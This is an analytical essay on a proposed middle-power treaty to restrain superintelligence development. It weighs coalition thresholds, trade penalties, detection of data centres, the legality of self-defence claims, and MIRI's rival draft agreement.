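The proposal builds on the forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, until it can overpower every other country. The race can then end in three ways: one country dominates the rest, people lose control of the AI and die out or never regain power, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war. War is most likely when progress is predictable or easy to observe, because the losing side can see that it is running out of time. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney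 examines a similar forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect great powers to stop a rival's project with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and power supplies.

Middle powers can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop a superpower on their own. They can ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, a strategy that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". They could do nothing if the ally broke its promises, and several other things also have to go right. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance of avoiding war, an 80% chance of keeping control of the AI, a 60% chance that its ally wins, and a 70% chance that the ally then keeps its promises. These figures are invented and fairly hopeful, but multiplied together they give the government only about a 27% chance of a good result.

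The forecast assumes that AI will matter more than anything else. By its own account, the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. It also assumes that both superpowers are racing for dominance, whereas AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes three competing views of what winning would mean.

A possible counterexample from Chatham House is the United Arab Emirates, which traded capital and energy for access to American models and data centres and became "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But the Emirates made that deal while the United States still wanted their money and electricity, which a country with superintelligence might not need. The American order of June 2026 also shut out Emirati users along with everyone else.

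It is possible to accept the forecast without supporting the treaty. Forethought expects superintelligence to be American and thinks the United States could end up producing 99% of world GDP, yet it gives the opposite advice, that middle powers should help the United States beat China and use that help to bargain for protection. This is close to the Vassal's Wager, except that the middle powers would negotiate their terms before the race ends.

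### How the treaty would work

Countries could sign early without immediately paying the costs or provoking a superpower, because the obligations would begin only when the coalition passed both thresholds. Amadori and colleagues chose 20% as large enough to put real pressure on the superpowers but small enough to reach without one. After that, the treaty would work in four steps:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
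2. If a state carries out dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of inspection, members impose penalties fixed in advance. These rise with each breach, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation.
3. All members impose each penalty at the same time, so that a superpower can't easily single out one of them for retaliation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

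For the inspection system, the proposers suggest borrowing from a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. A state that accepted inspection could keep using existing AI and developing safe applications.

Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow because each new member increases the disadvantages of staying outside. They think one superpower might eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too.

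### Which countries would be enough

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world GDP at about $128 trillion for 2026, so the members would need a combined GDP of about $25.6 trillion. They would also need about 1.66 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. The table uses IMF figures for GDP at market exchange rates and rounded population estimates.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both? |
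|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | 21% | 6% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six plus Taiwan, Switzerland, Norway, Singapore, Israel and New Zealand | 33% | 10% | No |
| Those twelve plus Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 35% | 19% | No |
| Those twelve plus Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico | 39% | 20.5% | Yes |
| India, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 15% | 22% | No |
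| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |

If almost every rich economy outside the United States signed, together they would still have only half the required population. Without India, they would need at least four populous partners, since even Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together would leave them slightly short. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stayed out to protect their security ties with Washington, the rest would probably need five.

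The EU and India could bring the treaty into force by themselves, but only just. If the Netherlands stayed out, their combined share of world GDP would fall to 19.9%. The table also counts the EU as one member, although its governments often disagree about foreign policy. Measuring GDP by purchasing power would raise India's share and lower Europe's, but it would not change the population shortfall.

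India therefore nearly has a veto, and it could demand large concessions for joining. When it hosted the 2026 summit, it emphasised access and development. For Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil too, using AI is a more immediate concern than superintelligence. A coalition that needs these countries would probably have to offer them money, computing power or guaranteed access to safe AI.

The population condition would make the treaty more representative, but population is a poor measure of leverage. MIRI argues that outsiders pose much less of a threat if they can't get advanced chips. The group of twelve in the table includes the supply chokepoints in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, yet it fails the treaty's test. The EU and India pass it, even though they have neither TSMC nor the Korean memory makers. Nigeria would add about 240 million people but no important part of the chip supply,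 while Taiwan would add only 0.3% of the world's people.

Taiwan would also need a special arrangement, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's draft, suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

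### Would members bear the losses?

There seems to be no published estimate of what the treaty would cost its members. The first loss would be access to AI. Because the superpowers would not be members at first, a Brazilian bank might lose access to its American model and a Kenyan ministry to its Chinese one. They would then have to use open-weight models they had already downloaded. Dutch and Taiwanese companies would also lose some of their largest customers.

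Complete isolation would cost far more. The United States and China account for about 42% of world GDP, twice the minimum for the coalition and more than the largest group in the table. If a country trades with others in proportion to the size of their economies, joining would mean cutting off both superpowers and losing 42% of its potential market. Staying out would at worst mean losing trade with the coalition's members, who at first make up only 20%. Economic pressure would therefore favour joining only after the coalition had doubled in size or one superpower had changed sides. This estimate leaves out many details, such as how much each country depends on one product, but it suggests that the growth Amadori and colleagues expect would not start by itself.

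Joint penalties spread the retaliation, but they don't rule out separate deals, such as an American offer to exempt Japan from a tariff if Japan leaves the coalition. One of the proposers has conceded that the first version of the treaty did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for countries that defect. Penalties for defecting might hold the coalition together after it formed, but they would make governments more nervous about signing.

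The same proposer thinks the real safeguard is deep conviction, because a government that expected superintelligence to destroy its country, even if everything went well for the winning superpower, would not give up the treaty for a trade deal. That is plausible, but it means that the governments of countries with a combined fifth of the world's population must believe something that few governments now seem to believe.

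MIRI expects small countries to hesitate to join because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity of their own. Under its plan, the United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, while richer members would help poorer ones with costs and share supervised computing power. In a treaty without the superpowers, Europe and perhaps India would have to pay for this monitoring and support. Other countries could free-ride until the penalties for non-members became serious.

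### Could the coalition detect a breach?

The largest data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so a data centre with 10,000 of them needs about 7 megawatts for the chips alone. Scher and colleagues list other signs, including waste heat, power lines and sales records. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) cites a project in which the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

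A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Scher and colleagues want inspectors inside the buildings because remote methods for checking how people use chips are still at an early stage. The middle powers could inspect one another's data centres, but they would need permission from the US or Chinese government to enter one in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

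At first this might not matter much, since American companies often announce their new models and building plans, and a coalition could impose penalties based on those announcements. But the penalties would give companies and governments good reason to stop making announcements, and some of the most important work already happens on models that developers keep private.

Members would not need American permission to offer whistleblowers protection and asylum, as Scher and colleagues propose. France or Canada could offer both to a researcher from a Californian laboratory. This would be useful because Scher and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, so a secret project would have to rely on people who might talk.

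MIRI's draft would require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. It would also ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. A small hidden project using 16 H100s at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach that limit.

Better methods would gradually weaken this limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same ability with a twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, and regulators would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 operations to keep that ability out of reach. MIRI therefore wants to ban some research on training methods and chips as well. A middle-power coalition could enforce that ban on its own researchers, but not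 on those in San Francisco or Hangzhou, who do much of the relevant work.

### The claim of self-defence

Countries can legally refuse to sell lithography machines, though broad trade bans could breach world trade rules unless the coalition's members could rely on a national security exception. Force is much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or attack one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can both veto a Council resolution, so the coalition would have to rely on self-defence.

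Some governments and lawyers accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to happen. Training an AI model would be a very unusual case, because the developer may intend no harm, nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, and it might be years away. By the time the danger was clear enough to satisfy a court, it might be too late to act, so the proposal aims to settle the question in advance. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. Members could agree to call dangerous AI research an armed attack, but the United States, as a non-member, would keep its full legal protection against being bombed for it.

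MIRI's draft makes a similar claim. Scher and colleagues point to earlier attacks on weapons programmes, including the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Those cases show that states sometimes use force in this way, but they don't establish that it is legal. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

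In all of these cases, strong states attacked weaker ones. Under the middle-power treaty, the targets would be two nuclear powers, one of which protects many of the likely members. A German threat to bomb an American data centre would not be credible, and trying to make it credible would be extremely dangerous. Cyber sabotage is more plausible, but it could also provoke retaliation, and a failed operation would end any chance of American cooperation.

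Limited action against a forbidden project would have a somewhat stronger legal basis under MIRI's draft, because the superpowers would be members and would have agreed in advance not to treat such action as aggression. It is doubtful whether a state can consent to this so far ahead, but relying on that consent is still easier to defend than applying the rule to a country that never accepted it.

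### Would pressure slow the race or speed it up?

The hopeful case for the treaty depends on the rivalry between the superpowers. China trails the United States in AI, so it might accept a limit that bound both countries. If China joined the largest coalition in the table, the members would have about 55% of world GDP against America's 26%. American leaders might then decide that a shared ban was better than isolation. But they might see the treaty as a Chinese attempt to take away their lead, and European governments would find it hard to convince them otherwise.

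Pressure could also make the leading country hurry. American companies had bought millions of chips by 2026, and these would keep working after an embargo. The US government might use them for one large push before they wore out, while paying for factories to replace Dutch and Korean supplies. South Korea similarly paid to replace Japanese supplies after Japan restricted exports in 2019. MIRI acknowledges that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought others could not stop it in time, and that rivals might then abandon their restraint and join in.

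The proposers themselves also forecast that war becomes more likely when laggards can see clearly how far ahead the leader is. A coalition that monitored both superpowers and published its findings might therefore show China exactly when to attack. The findings could calm both sides if they showed that both had stopped developing superintelligence, but that would require inspections that neither has accepted.

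A gentler approach would begin with restraints that each side wants for its own protection, even if it distrusts the other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* gives two examples: keeping military AI from escalating without authorisation, and crisis lines for when an automated system raises an alarm. Both would give the superpowers some practice in keeping agreements, though neither would prevent superintelligence.

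### MIRI's draft and its two founders

MIRI's draft starts with the superpowers, while the middle-power treaty proposed by Amadori and colleagues is meant to bring them in last. The two proposals could complement each other, because MIRI's draft provides detailed rules and the middle-power treaty provides a way to press reluctant superpowers to accept them.

| | Middle-power treaty | MIRI's draft |
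|---|---|---|
| Founders | Middle powers | United States and China |
| Condition for starting | 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Agreement between the two founders |
| Limits on training | Borrowed from a framework such as MIRI's | Ban above 10^24 operations; approval needed above 10^22 |
| Inspection | Possible only in countries that accept it | Inspectors in monitored data centres, including American and Chinese ones |
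| Pressure on other states | Trade restrictions, rising to complete isolation | Export controls and sanctions |
| Use of force | Claimed as self-defence in extreme cases | Last resort, reviewed by the two founders |

A ban would be far more effective if it started with the superpowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If America and China paused together, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. A ban that applied only to middle powers would not delay any frontier developer, so their treaty would depend entirely on its pressure on countries outside it.

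The drawback for smaller members is that the superpowers would run almost everything. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would control the budget, choose the director and be able to change the treaty by agreement between the two. Both countries would send inspectors to approve any training run above 10^22 operations, including one at a university in Nairobi. That threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU treats a language model as general-purpose. Any member could request a surprise inspection, but the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The two could still use their intelligence services to watch each other, an alternative that smaller members would not have.

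MIRI's draft allows for a larger council, and countries with leverage over AI development, such as the Netherlands, might bargain for a seat. Smaller countries would also benefit because the council's members would pay the regular budget and everyone could keep using existing AI models. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive alliance in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat. Minor allies have rarely had an equal say in such alliances, but they have often preferred joining to facing the threat alone.

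Middle powers with their own AI companies would lose more. The limit of 10^24 operations is less than developers used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in 2025, so Mistral in France and the Korean developers would probably have to stop training new flagship models. The treaty would also make the jointly owned frontier laboratory illegal.

Neither plan has the political support it needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route that starts with promises not to use AI to attack power grids and other vital systems. Later stages would add secure communication lines, advance notice of large training runs, and finally enforceable limits. Middle powers could help with the early stages by funding research on inspection methods and testing them in their own data centres, which would be useful under either treaty.

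### Leicht's objection and the problem of timing

Leicht credits the proposers with being honest about what it would take to stop American and Chinese development from outside, but he thinks their plan shows that it can't be done. The plan commits each country to an all-out confrontation, offers no "off-ramps" if the confrontation goes badly, and greatly rewards the first member to leave. He adds that if the plan became a prominent part of AI safety advocacy, American officials would see it as an attempt to regulate their economy without American voters' consent.

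Amadori and colleagues respond that diplomacy and trade restrictions may be enough if middle powers act early, because the superpowers are not yet sure that superintelligence is close or that it would let them win. Later, a superpower that expected total victory within a few years might accept almost any temporary loss. If middle powers waited, they would need more demanding measures and have a smaller chance of success.

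That is a good reason to prepare, but governments are least willing to act early, when acting is easiest, because the danger still looks remote. By the time enough of them are frightened, economic pressure may no longer work. The plan depends on a period when 20% of the world is convinced and the superpowers are still undecided, and nobody knows whether such a period will occur.

Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger of superintelligence and called for binding limits. ControlAI has asked Canada to negotiate an international ban, with support from politicians in several parties. But these are individual legislators, and no government appears to have adopted the middle-power treaty. In June 2026 Miotti urged the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an agreement,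 which would be a much easier route if Washington were willing.

Leicht's own argument gives one reason to keep working on the treaty's details. He warns that middle powers could become desperate enough to use their control over chip supplies to halt AI development, even though it would be "economically suicidal". An embargo improvised in a panic would be more dangerous than one with published limits and a clear way to end it. MIRI's draft requires a country that uses force to state publicly what would make it stop. The middle-power treaty could apply the same rule to every penalty, starting with the first export ban, which would give both sides the ways to de-escalate that Leicht says are missing.
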